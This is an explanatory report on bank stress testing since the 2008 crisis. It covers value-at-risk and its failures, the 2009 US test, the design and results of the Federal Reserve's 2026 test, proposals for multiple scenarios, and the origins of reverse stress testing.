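# Reverse stress testing and hypothetical adverse scenarios in bank supervision since 2008

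## How was bank risk measured before 2008, and why did measures built on past data fail?

A bank stress test calculates what an adverse scenario would do to a bank. The scenario describes a course of events and gives values for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The result is usually an estimate of the bank's losses and remaining capital. A reverse stress test starts with a bad outcome, such as the loss of a set share of capital or the end of a viable business, and looks for plausible scenarios that would produce it. Stress tests existed before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and US law had already set one for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But they became central to bank supervision only afterwards, beginning with the US test of the largest banks in 2009. Supervisors turned to hypothetical scenarios because the measures they had trusted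 until then, which banks estimated from past data, had failed. A newer question is whether the same approach could find weak points in AI developers' safeguards.

### Capital

A bank funds its loans and securities mostly with borrowed money, chiefly deposits and bonds. Its capital is what it owns minus what it owes. This part belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses first. If a bank with £100 billion of assets and £94 billion of debts loses £2 billion on bad loans, its capital falls from £6 billion to £4 billion and its depositors lose nothing. If it loses £7 billion, it can no longer repay everyone, and in practice many of its lenders will have tried to get their money back well before then.

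Regulators multiply each of a bank's assets by a risk weight, because a government bond is less likely to go bad than a loan to a property developer, and add up the results. Suppose the bank above holds £20 billion of government bonds at a weight of zero, £40 billion of mortgages at 50% and £40 billion of business loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are then £60 billion. The CET1 ratio is a bank's Common Equity Tier 1 capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. This is the highest-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. If the bank has £6 billion of it, the ratio is 10%. A loss of £1.8 billion would reduce the ratio to 7% if the risk-weighted assets stayed the same, a fall of 300 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point).

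The capital ratios of 2007 gave little warning of the crisis. They used a looser definition of capital than the CET1 ratio, which supervisors introduced afterward. Both ratios reflect losses that a bank has already recorded and risk weights that have already been set.

### Value-at-risk

Besides loans, a large bank holds shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives whose prices move every day. Banks adopted value-at-risk (VaR) to measure the risk of these holdings, known as the trading book. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the body in Basel that publishes the global bank standards, defines VaR as the worst expected loss on a portfolio over a given period at a chosen confidence level. More exactly, the 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the loss over the period has at most a 1% chance of exceeding.

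Value at risk (VaR) grew out of the stock market crash of October 1987, according to *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), a speech by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. By 1989 the chairman of JP Morgan was calling for a "4:15 Report" that combined all the firm's market risk and showed how much it could lose if the next day turned out relatively bad. Regulators adopted the idea from 1997. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, set out the rules, with the changes made after the crisis, in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009). A bank using its own model had to calculate VaR daily at the 99% level for a ten-day move in prices, using at least one year of data. It had to hold capital of at least three times its average VaR over the previous sixty business days.

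The easiest way to compute VaR is to apply each past day's price changes to the portfolio the bank holds today. This gives a list of the gains and losses that the portfolio would have made. The bank sorts the list and reads off the loss that only 1% of the days exceeded.

Over 500 calm trading days, about two years, a £100 million portfolio would have lost more than £1.3 million on five days, or 1% of the total, so its one-day VaR is £1.3 million. If the record is extended back another 500 days to include a market panic, the ten worst losses all come from the panic and range from £3.6 million to £8.3 million. Ten days are 1% of a thousand and the eleventh worst loss is £3.5 million, so the VaR rises to £3.5 million, even though the portfolio has not changed. Banks could scale a one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten. With the multiplier of three, the capital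 requirement is then about £12 million on the short record and £33 million on the long one.

A second method replaces the list with a formula. The bank estimates the standard deviation of daily returns, which measures their typical distance from the average, and assumes that returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The 99% VaR is then about 2.33 standard deviations. This method needs less data, but it also assumes the shape of the curve far from the middle, where there are hardly any observations to check it against.

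### August 2007

These methods were first tested in the week of 6 August 2007, when a group of hedge funds that pick shares by computer model lost heavily. The funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so market-wide moves should have cancelled out. One of them, Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund, fell by more than 30% that week, according to the bank's finance chief, David Viniar, in Institutional Investor's *dog days of alpha*. Viniar told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

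Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how often a 25-sigma (25-standard-deviation) day would occur under a normal distribution, assuming 250 trading days a year.

| Daily loss of at least | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days |
| 3 standard deviations | 741 trading days, about 3 years |
| 4 standard deviations | 126 years |
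| 5 standard deviations | 13,932 years |
| 7 standard deviations | 3.1 billion years |
| 10 standard deviations | 5.2 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

A single 25-standard-deviation day is about as likely as winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row, and Viniar described several such days. Haldane reached a similar figure and concluded that the model was wrong.

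A report of a 25-sigma loss is strong evidence that the model behind the figure is wrong, and hardly evidence of bad luck. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, uses Bayes' rule to make the same argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about an earlier case, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. After the fund collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the event a "10 sigma" one. The chance of a 10-sigma move is about 8 in 10²⁴ if returns follow the normal distribution, but 1 in 203 if they follow the fat-tailed distribution Taleb picks, in which extreme moves are far more common. The event is therefore about 6 × 10²⁰ times likelier under fat tails. Someone who had given fat tails only one chance in ten billion beforehand should afterwards favour them by tens of billions to one.

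Dowd and colleagues also considered fat tails but dismissed them as no help to the banks, since a probability a hundred decimal places larger would still be absurdly small. That goes too far, because on Taleb's curve a move of 25 units comes about once in 1,250 trading days, or every five years. The curve is an extreme choice (its standard deviation is infinite, so the units are only units of scale), but it shows that an event that is practically impossible with thin tails can happen every few years with fat ones.

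The financial journalist Felix Salmon (2007), in *One Question for David Viniar*, raised the more basic question of what exactly had moved by 25 standard deviations, given that markets that week were volatile but not wildly so. The answer is unclear from Viniar's remark. Khandani and Lo (2007) come closest to an answer in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*. They had no access to the funds' books, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same family, which bought the previous day's losing shares and bet against the previous day's winners. The strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, 6.85% in all, then gained 5.92% on 10 August. The broad market indexes showed no remarkable moves on 7 and 8 August.

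"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" measures the strategy's three-day loss against its volatility in 2006, when the daily standard deviation was 0.52%, and gets 7.6 standard deviations. The paper's own table puts the daily standard deviation for 2000 at 1.68%. By that measure the same loss is about 2.4 standard deviations, which under a normal distribution would happen in roughly one in a hundred three-day periods. The loss may have seemed impossible in good part because it was compared with a calm year.

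Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly in August 2007, perhaps because of losses on mortgage credit elsewhere. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds cut their positions in turn. Goldman Sachs (2007) gave a similar explanation when it announced a $3 billion investment in its fund, saying that overlapping trades, volatility and correlations had all risen together. Using transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) added in a later study of the same title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, that dealers who normally absorb such sales had temporarily withdrawn their capital from 8 August. Managers had generally not known how crowded their part of the market had become, and a longer record would not have shown them, because the crowding had developed since 1998. When the 2007 study ran the same simulated strategy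 through August 1998, the month Russia defaulted and Long-Term Capital began to collapse, it found no comparable stress.

John Gieve (2009), in *Seven lessons from the last three years*, his farewell speech as deputy governor of the Bank of England, applied this point to the whole boom. Many banks' models used one year of data, and at most ten. Adding the crisis months raised measured risk by half, and in some cases doubled it. But he argued that relabelling August 2007 as a 5-sigma event "rather misses the point". Debts and imbalances had grown for years, making a painless end less likely. Volatility stayed low over the same years, so measured risk fell while actual risk rose. This is a worse fault than noise or a short sample because the error is largest just before the crash.

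The Basel Committee found that losses in most banks' trading books during the crisis were significantly higher than the minimum capital the old rules had required for those books. By February 2009, British and other authorities were rescuing institutions in successive rounds, and the insurer AIG alone had lost over $60 billion on credit derivatives.

### Why the banks' own stress tests were mild

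Banks used stress tests as well as value-at-risk. Haldane told an audience of stress-testing professionals that 2008 might go down as the year stress testing failed, and he blamed three market failures.

His first explanation was disaster myopia. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they recall one, so their estimate falls as the last disaster recedes, and below some threshold they treat it as zero. The models of the period had the same bias because their data came largely from what he called the Golden Decade, 1998 to 2007. The long-run standard deviation of British economic growth was four times its level in that decade, and that of unemployment was five times. By that decade's distribution of share returns, October 1987, the month of Black Monday, would have been a 6.5-sigma event. When he extended the data into the crisis, VaR figures for a sample of British banks rose by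 almost 60% on average. He computed these from the banks' share prices, not their trading books, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure the banks' own errors.

Stress tests had the same weakness because the severity of their scenarios was also based on recent history. British banks had to simulate a one-in-25-year stress. In 2007, the worst growth figure of the previous 25 years was -1.4%, but the average for such a stress since 1857 was -3.8%.

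Network externalities came second on the list. A bank's safety depends on its counterparties, and on their counterparties, whose positions it cannot see. Diversification across assets also helps less than it appears to, because prices that move separately in quiet times tend to fall together in a crisis. When Haldane recalculated the banks' VaR assuming that other institutions were in trouble at the same time, the median rose by around 40%. In a 2005 survey he cites, only a small minority of firms considered how several simultaneous shocks would affect their balance sheets.

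The last failure Haldane described was one of incentives. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, held seminars with banks on stress testing. At the first one, officials learned that the stresses banks routinely ran were very modest. They asked why, expecting to hear about short memories or the difficulty of modelling networks. One banker said instead that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, he explained, staff would lose their bonuses and probably their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in anyway to save the bank and others like it. Haldane concedes that events proved the banker right on both counts.

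This is one remark, recalled years later by an official, so we cannot tell from it how many bankers reasoned that way. Other evidence supports it, however. When working with the authorities, some banks objected that a new stress test on a common scenario would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year, for regulatory purposes. A tool that slow cannot have guided daily decisions, and the official called it "regulatory camouflage". *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that the Basel supervisors had also found that banks used unrealistically mild scenarios and often ignored the results.

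Gieve remembers the attitude of chief executives a little differently. When the Bank of England took its warnings to them in London and New York, they generally agreed that a correction was coming, but nearly all of them trusted their risk systems and hedges to protect them. That sounds more like sincere confidence than a bet on rescue. Both can be true of the same bank if the staff who might have produced an alarming number had no reason to, and the executives were reassured because they saw none.

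### The defence of value-at-risk, and the repairs

Defenders of VaR reply that it was meant to describe a relatively bad day, which is what JP Morgan's chairman wanted to know about, and not the worst cases. Losses should exceed a one-day VaR at 99% on two or three trading days a year, but the figure does not show by how much. Stress testing is meant to cover those larger losses, and the Basel rules also required it of any bank that used its own VaR model. On this view, people were wrong to treat the limit of losses in normal conditions as the most a bank could lose.

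The defence is right about the definition, but it does not address the other fault, which is that estimates based on a calm period misplace the 1% threshold itself. In the example above, £1.3 million and £3.5 million are both estimates of the same threshold. Regulators also did use the measure for losses beyond the threshold, since they set the capital meant to absorb those losses as a multiple of it.

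Regulators have since made two corrections. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed value-at-risk (VaR). The bank keeps its current portfolio, the 99% level and the ten-day horizon, but runs the model on data from a continuous 12-month period of severe stress relevant to that portfolio, such as 2007/2008. It must hold capital against the sum of the ordinary and stressed figures. In the example, the 500 turbulent days alone give a one-day VaR of £4.4 million, and later quiet years would not lower that figure. DerivSource, a derivatives news site, reported that an official impact study found the package of changes would raise average capital for trading books to two or three times its existing level.

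The other repair was to measure the losses beyond the threshold. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond the VaR point. In the example's longer record, the ten days beyond the 99% threshold average £5.0 million. Had the worst of them cost £80 million instead of £8.3 million, the VaR would still be £3.5 million, but the expected shortfall would rise to £12.2 million. The current standard, in the copy published as Better Regulation's *MAR33 Internal models approach*, sets the threshold at 97.5%. If losses followed the bell curve, expected shortfall at that threshold would almost exactly equal the old 99% VaR, so the change matters only where extreme losses are more common than the curve predicts. Banks must base the figure on the 12 months in which their portfolio would have lost most,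 and according to the BIS text they must search a record that reaches back at least to 2007.

| Measure | What it reports | What it still takes from history |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | The loss that 1% of outcomes should exceed | Everything: the size, frequency and joint movement of price changes in the recent record |
| Stressed value-at-risk | The same, as if a bad year had returned | Which year counts as bad, and how prices moved together in it |
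| Expected shortfall | The average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes | The worst year since at least 2007, and the size of its few largest losses |

A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is about six days. Banks also have difficulty with anything they did not trade in the stress year or lack prices for from that year. The rule lets them compute the stressed figure from a reduced set of risk factors, then scale it up by the current ratio of the full-set figure to the reduced-set figure. That works if the missing factors would move in a crisis in about the same proportion to the others as they do now, but relationships of this kind changed in August 2007.

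### Hidden assumptions

The failed measures all relied on hidden assumptions, which are conditions that a plan or safeguard depends on but that its users have not stated or tested. The share-picking funds depended on being able to sell without many similar funds selling at the same time. Banks with short data records depended on the next few years resembling the last few.

The repaired measures make banks hold more capital, which protects them against many causes of loss, including ones that no one has thought of. Finding out what a bank is relying on is a separate task with a stricter standard. A test surfaces a hidden assumption if the people relying on it come to state it and check it before events put it to the test. At the seminar, a banker stated an assumption that had been hidden from the supervisors, that the government would pay for a real catastrophe. But nobody went on to work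 out what the banks' plans were worth without that assumption before it was tested in the autumn of 2008.

Haldane wanted the authorities to write severe common scenarios themselves, because they ought to be less prone to disaster myopia than the banks. This is hard to reconcile with his admission, earlier in the speech, that officials were just as likely to succumb to it and that their pre-crisis tests relied too heavily on the good years. He also backed a Financial Services Authority proposal that banks "test to destruction" their balance sheets through reverse stress tests, to find out what it would take to break them. This approach does not depend on anyone choosing the right scenario in advance.

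## How does a supervisory stress test turn a hypothetical scenario into a verdict on a bank?

In a supervisory stress test, the authority sets the scenario and the rules for many banks at once. Haldane wanted the British authorities to work this way. US supervisors were the first to do it in public, in the spring of 2009.

### The US test of 2009

In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and the other US bank supervisors began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), a test of the country's 19 largest banking groups, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. At the end of 2008 all 19 had met their minimum capital requirements, many by a wide margin, but investors no longer trusted their capital ratios. The Federal Reserve later explained in a policy document that investors saw the ratios as lagging indicators.

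The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes the method. Supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one close to the consensus forecast and one with a deeper and longer recession. Each bank estimated its losses and income under both. Supervisors gave the banks ranges of loss rates as a guide (in the worse scenario, 18% to 20% of credit card balances over two years), but a bank could depart from them if it could justify doing so. Supervisors then checked the banks' figures against their own benchmarks and settled on final estimates. Finally, they calculated how much capital each bank would need immediately to end 2010 with Tier 1 capital, the main regulatory measure at the time, above 6% of risk-weighted assets, and the common equity portion of that capital above 4%.

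In the worse scenario, the 19 groups lost about $600 billion. They lost 9.1% of their loans, a higher two-year rate than US commercial banks had suffered at any time since 1920. Ten of the groups needed a total of $185 billion more capital. By the time the results came out in May, asset sales, capital restructurings and better earnings than expected had already covered much of this, leaving $75 billion to raise. The shortfall was almost entirely in common equity, because the ten groups had enough total Tier 1 capital but held too much of it in preferred shares and similar instruments.

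Supervisors normally keep the findings of bank examinations secret. This time they published losses and capital needs bank by bank. Geithner (2009) wrote in *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program* that this would let individuals and markets judge the strength of the banks. A bank with a shortfall had a month to write a plan and about six months to carry it out, and it could apply to the Treasury for capital to use until private investors came in. The Treasury's support made publishing bad news less dangerous, because investors knew that any shortfall would be filled.

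Barr (2025), in *Preserving the dynamism and credibility of stress testing*, credits the test with helping to restore confidence, and a Bank of England official said in 2025 that it let people feel able to judge that the worst of the crisis had passed. Both had taken part, Barr at the Treasury and the Bank official at the Federal Reserve. Their account is plausible, but the test's effect can't be separated from that of the public money behind it. The Treasury already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 groups. If the test had found the same capital shortfalls with nobody ready to cover them, it could have made the panic worse.

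### How the tests became routine

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires the Federal Reserve to test large banks regularly. European authorities ran EU-wide tests in 2009 and 2010 and have continued them since. The European Banking Authority coordinates these tests, and the European Central Bank (ECB) checks the results of the largest euro-area banks, which it supervises. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority tested banks one at a time during the crisis. The Bank of England ran its first public test of all the major UK banks together in 2014 and repeated the exercise yearly for most of the following decade.

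In 2009, supervisors used stress tests to identify which banks needed money immediately. Since then, they have used them to judge how much capital each bank should hold in case of a recession, and the three regimes do this in different ways.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nine quarters, in quarterly steps | Three years, in yearly steps | Five years, in yearly steps |
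| Frequency | Every year; every other year for some smaller banks | Every other year | Every other year for the full test, with lighter exercises between |
| Whose models | The Federal Reserve's, using data from the banks | Mostly the banks' own, under a common method that supervisors enforce | The banks' own, combined with the Bank of England's models and judgement |
| Effect on capital | Direct: the projected fall in the ratio goes into the requirement | Indirect: supervisors weigh the result when they set capital for each bank | Indirect: the result informs the capital buffers |

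American supervisors have the least discretion once the models and the scenario are set, so banks argue about the models and the scenarios. European and British supervisors have more discretion, and outsiders find it harder to see how a result led to a particular requirement.

### Choosing the scenario

The Federal Reserve's 2026 test is the easiest to follow because so much of it is public. It starts with a hypothetical recession. Under the 2019 version of its scenario design policy, the Federal Reserve first sets the rise in unemployment, which is 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters and in most cases takes the rate to at least 10%. House prices fall enough to lower their ratio to income per head by about a quarter or more. Staff then choose values for the other variables that fit the rise in unemployment, using economic models, the record of past recessions and their own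 judgement.

This rule makes the test harder in good times. If unemployment is 4%, the scenario has to add 6 points to reach 10%, but if it is already 8%, the scenario adds only 3 to 5. The designers reasoned that risks build up in a boom and are hard to see while it lasts. The rule partly corrects the fault Gieve found in the banks' models, which made a boom look safe.

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives quarterly values for 28 variables. In the scenario, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, and share prices fall by 58% within three quarters. Households spend less, and companies cut jobs and investment. Unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices fall by 39%, and the interest rate on three-month government debt drops almost to zero. Banks with large trading books face an extra,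 sudden shock to market prices, and those with large trading or custody businesses must also absorb the default of their biggest counterparty.

### From scenario to losses and income

Models then use these values to produce a loss rate for each portfolio. The transmission channel, the route by which an event turns into losses, differs by type of loan. Cardholders who lose their jobs stop paying, and a developer whose building has lost 39% of its value can't refinance the loan on it.

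A hypothetical bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €14 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 14%. It holds €20 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero and the €140 billion of loans shown here. The loss rates are the averages that the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) reports for American banks over the nine quarters of the test.

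| | Loans, € billion | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets, € billion | Loss rate | Loss, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 80 | 50% | 40 | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 | 9.0% | 3.6 |
| Commercial property loans | 10 | 100% | 10 | 8.8% | 0.9 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 100% | 10 | 17.1% | 1.7 |
| Total | 140 | | 100 | 5.3% | 7.4 |

Mortgages make up more than half of the lending but cause only a sixth of the losses, while credit cards make up a fourteenth of the lending and cause almost a quarter of the losses.

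A bank goes on earning money in a recession. Supervisors project its interest income, fees and running costs, and call the balance pre-provision net revenue, which is profit before any charge for bad loans. For the American banks in 2026 this came to 3% of assets over the nine quarters. At that rate the example bank, with assets of €160 billion, earns €4.8 billion, so it ends the test €2.6 billion poorer, with a ratio of 11.4%. (This leaves out taxes, dividends and changes in the value of the bonds.)

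### The lowest ratio, and how supervisors use it

The verdict depends on the bank's lowest capital ratio during the scenario, which usually comes before the end. Accounting rules require a bank to set money aside for losses when it expects them, so most of the charge falls early in a recession, while income is steadier. Suppose the example bank takes three-quarters of the €7.4 billion in the first year.

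| | Charge for bad loans, € billion | Income, € billion | CET1 capital at end, € billion | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 14.0 | 14.0% |
| First year | 5.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 10.6% |
| Second year | 1.5 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 11.2% |
| Last quarter | 0.4 | 0.6 | 11.4 | 11.4% |

The ratio falls by 340 basis points to a low of 10.6%. About 80 basis points of that fall are due to timing alone. Risk-weighted assets stay at €100 billion because the Federal Reserve assumes that a bank's assets remain roughly the same throughout.

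Small changes in the inputs matter a good deal. If business loans lost 15% instead of 9%, the low point would be 8.8%. That six-point difference is small compared with the range in the 2026 results, where projected loss rates on business loans ran from 3.4% at one bank to 48.5% at another.

In the United States, supervisors use the fall in the ratio to set a requirement called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals that fall plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If the example bank planned to pay out €0.5 billion, its buffer would be 3.9%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5% gives a total requirement of 8.4%, and the largest banks face a further surcharge. A bank that drops below its total faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The example bank has a ratio of 14%, so it would avoid these limits.

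A British supervisor would compare the 10.6% with a hurdle rate, the lowest ratio the test allows, and ask the bank for a new capital plan if it fell short. The Bank of England says 2016 was the last time it asked a bank for one because of a stress test.

### The results of 2026

The Federal Reserve tested 32 banks in 2026 and projected losses of $708 billion. Loans accounted for $625 billion of this, and credit cards alone for $203 billion. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the test and recovered to 12.7% by the end. Over the whole period, their income exceeded their losses and provisions by only $1.2 billion before tax, so nearly all of the temporary fall occurred because the losses and provisions were recorded before the income that offset them.

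Every bank stayed above the 4.5% minimum. First Citizens came closest, with a low of 6.7%, followed by Ally at 7.8%. The brokerage group Charles Schwab started at 30.4% and never fell below 32.2%, because it has few risky loans and its income exceeded its losses from the beginning. The hypothetical recession, though severe, left Schwab better capitalised than before, so it was a poor test of that bank, even if it was useful for testing others.

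The combined fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in recent years. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), loan losses rose because banks had lent about 10% more during 2025, much of it on credit cards and to companies, and because the scenario was harsher on corporate bonds and commercial property. But projected interest income also rose, which limited the fall. The comparison with 2025 is rough, since only 22 banks took part that year.

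The 2026 results have not changed any bank's capital requirement. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so it could first take account of public comments on its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results (Levy Economics Institute, *Smoothing the Stress Test*, 2026).

### Where history comes back in

Supervisors draw much of a hypothetical scenario from the past. The Federal Reserve calls its method the recession approach and says that the scenario should resemble American recessions since the Second World War. Several of the 2026 figures have a specific precedent.

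| Variable | In the 2026 scenario | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | Peaks at 10% | The average peak in three severe recessions |
| Yield on 5-year US government bonds | Falls 2.4 points | Fell 2.6 points between late 2007 and early 2009 |
| Yield on 10-year US government bonds | Falls 1.8 points | Fell 1.6 points over the same period |
| GDP in the euro area, the UK and Japan | About 7.5% below the baseline | The gap in early 2009 between actual GDP and the forecasts of April 2008 |

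The links between the variables are also estimated from past data. A small economic model derives GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates from the path of unemployment. In this model, inflation falls when unemployment rises, and the central bank responds by cutting rates. The model therefore can't produce a recession with high inflation and rising rates, like the one in the mid-1970s.

The designers know about this weakness, and their policy lets them add "salient risks", which look unusually large at the time even if past recessions give no guide to them. Earlier scenarios included an oil price shock and a hard landing in China. The 2026 scenario had a steeper fall in share prices than the previous year's because shares had risen so much in the meantime. When the Federal Reserve consulted on the policy, some respondents wanted events with no precedent, such as a war with North Korea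 or the collapse of Bitcoin, while others complained that the scenarios were already worse than any post-war recession and therefore implausible. Supervisors are likely to rely more on precedent the more directly the result sets capital, because it is easier to defend a capital requirement by pointing to 2008 than to a war that has not happened.

The test relies on history a second time in its loss models. Suppose credit card losses ran at 4% a year when unemployment was 5%, and at 10% a year when it was 10%. A straight line through those two points adds 1.2 percentage points of losses for each point of unemployment, so a scenario with 10% unemployment produces a 10% loss rate again. If lenders have since taken on weaker borrowers, the estimate changes only if the model includes a variable that captures the difference. Real models are much more detailed and can produce losses outside past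 experience. The mortgage losses projected in 2009 were far above anything the commercial banks had recorded, because house prices had fallen so far and the supervisors had asked for detailed data on each bank's borrowers. But the models still rely on borrowers reacting to falling prices and lost jobs much as they did before.

The old fault of the value-at-risk models returns most plainly in the income projections. The Federal Reserve explains that its current models project higher interest income under stress when recent interest income has been strong. Banks had a good year in 2025, so the 2026 test projected more income for them in a hypothetical slump. The models therefore project more income in good times, just when the scenario becomes harsher by design.

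The capital test concentrates on bad loans and market losses and leaves the risk that depositors or lenders withdraw their money to other exercises. In 2019 the Federal Reserve considered adding a rise in the cost of wholesale funding, the large short-term loans that banks take from other institutions and investors. It called reliance on funding that can be quickly withdrawn a key risk that the test did not address, but it postponed the change to do more research. A bank can therefore pass even if it relies on such funding. The policy makes clear that the test does not check this risk, but someone who sees only the final ratio may not know that.

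### One scenario or several?

In 2026, Til Schuermann argued that using several scenarios instead of one might improve supervisory tests more than any other change. He worked on the crisis response at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and now advises banks and public authorities at the consultancy Oliver Wyman. His main example is the 2023 test. Central banks were raising interest rates quickly to fight inflation, but the Federal Reserve's only stress scenario was the usual recession with falling rates. Rates cannot rise and fall in the same scenario, so making the recession more severe would not have tested banks against rising rates. Silicon Valley Bank failed that March after higher rates had cut the value of its bonds.

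Whether interest rates rise or fall makes a large difference to the example bank. Suppose its €20 billion of government bonds lose about 5% of their value for each point that rates rise, and that the losses count against its capital. A 3-point rise would reduce its capital by €3 billion, almost as much as the whole fall in the recession scenario, while a 2-point drop would add €2 billion. In a test with falling rates, gains on the bonds therefore offset other losses. This happened for some of the largest banks in the actual 2026 test, where lower rates produced unrealised gains on securities that count towards capital.

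Schuermann and the economist Natasha Sarin propose running three to five scenarios and basing each bank's capital requirement on the average of its two worst results. If three scenarios lowered the example bank's ratio by 340, 420 and 150 basis points, the requirement would use 380, the average of the two largest declines. The worst scenarios would differ from bank to bank, which is useful when a credit card lender and a trading house take the same test. Averaging also keeps a single extreme scenario from determining the requirement by itself.

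He also recommends that scenarios run for three years in quarterly steps, because a yearly step can hide a quarter in which losses arrive before the income to cover them. He wants both banks and supervisors to build models and to run their tests at the same time, since supervisors can compare many banks but each bank knows its own business better. He would test the largest banks every year and the next tier every other year.

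To make room for this work, Schuermann would give up documentation and complexity in the models. He argues that simple models tend to hold up better in extreme conditions and that the elaborate ones now in use give a false sense of precision. This trade-off is reasonable if the purpose is to find weak points, but it is harder to defend when the output sets a legal requirement to a tenth of a percentage point, because a bank that objects to its number will want to see the detail.

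The same burdens are part of the case for using fewer scenarios. In its 2019 policy, the Federal Reserve said it would normally build specific risks into its existing scenarios rather than add new ones, though a year with many unrelated risks might need more. It still had a second, milder stress scenario then, which could have depicted high inflation or an oil shock. By 2026 only the baseline and one severe scenario remained. The Bank of England went further in cutting the workload, announcing in November 2024 that it would run the full test every other year. It argued that banks were now much better capitalised and that a lighter burden would support the sector's competitiveness and leave room to study other risks.

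The Bank's own practice suggests that the burden comes mainly from the banks' submissions and much less from the number of scenarios. In 2024 it ran a desk-based test with its own models and didn't ask the banks for projections, which made it practical to run two scenarios. In one, demand collapsed and interest rates fell rapidly. In the other, a supply shock pushed up inflation and interest rates. The United States lacked this pair of scenarios in 2023.

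One drawback of a desk-based test is that the supervisor's calculation can find a weakness without anyone at the bank having to state or check the assumption behind it. The same is true of the main American test, although large US banks must also run their own tests.

The Federal Reserve has since accepted a second scenario for the market-shock part of its test. Under its final rules of September 2026, banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. The test will still use only one recession scenario.

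### Exploratory scenarios

Supervisors can also widen the range of scenarios by separating some of them from capital requirements. They run these exploratory scenarios to learn about a risk, and the results do not directly affect how much capital a bank must hold. The Bank of England introduced them in 2015 for risks that do not rise and fall with lending and asset prices. In 2022 it published the results of one on climate change. The Federal Reserve followed with two in 2024.

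When a test sets no capital requirement, supervisors can try an unfamiliar scenario without having to prove that it is plausible enough to justify one. Banks have less reason to skew their answers, especially as the authorities usually publish only combined results. But banks have less reason to assign their best people to the exercise, and nothing obliges them to act on the findings.

The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, examined how financial firms' responses to a severe market shock affect one another, which ordinary tests leave out. The Bank asked banks and other financial firms how they would behave, then ran a second round in which the conditions could reflect their first responses. If many firms planned to sell the same assets, the sales would push prices down further. A fund might plan to renew its short-term borrowing while its lender planned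 to cut back. The share-picking funds of August 2007 lacked this kind of information about one another. Comparing the fund's and lender's plans gives both firms a reason to state their assumptions, which a projection of loan losses does not.

The pandemic led the Bank to vary its methods in another way. In 2020 it started with the capital losses banks had suffered in its 2019 test and worked backwards to find how much worse the economy would have to get for them to lose that much capital.

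## How does a reverse stress test work, and what do the rules require?

The Bank of England's 2020 calculation was a reverse stress test of many banks at once. By then, British banks had been running their own for almost ten years, because a rule adopted after the 2008 financial crisis requires each bank to work out what would make it fail.

### From a British proposal to the current rules

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had the idea of reverse stress testing before the crisis. Brough (2017), in *Stress Testing A Regulators View*, recalls that the FSA named three types of stress test in a 2005 discussion paper. One repeated past events, another used a severe but unlikely risk, and the third, the reverse stress test, explored a firm's "point of failure".

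In 2008, a year after the run on the mortgage bank Northern Rock, the FSA proposed to make the reverse test compulsory. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *FSA plans reverse stress tests* that the regulator thought British stress testing was too weak to prevent a repeat. According to Finance Train's summary, *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*, the FSA wanted firms to survive long enough after trouble began for confidence to return. It did not expect to prevent every failure, but if confidence did not return, it wanted there to be time to restructure the firm, sell it or wind it down in an orderly way.

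In its response, *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009), the Actuarial Profession called the name "reverse stress test" misleading and suggested "business model stress test" instead. It also saw no case for including insurers, since many had closed to new business and still found reinsurers willing to deal with them. This is a fair point about insurers, but a bank is more exposed to a loss of confidence because many of its depositors can withdraw their money at any time. The FSA still applied the rule to most insurers.

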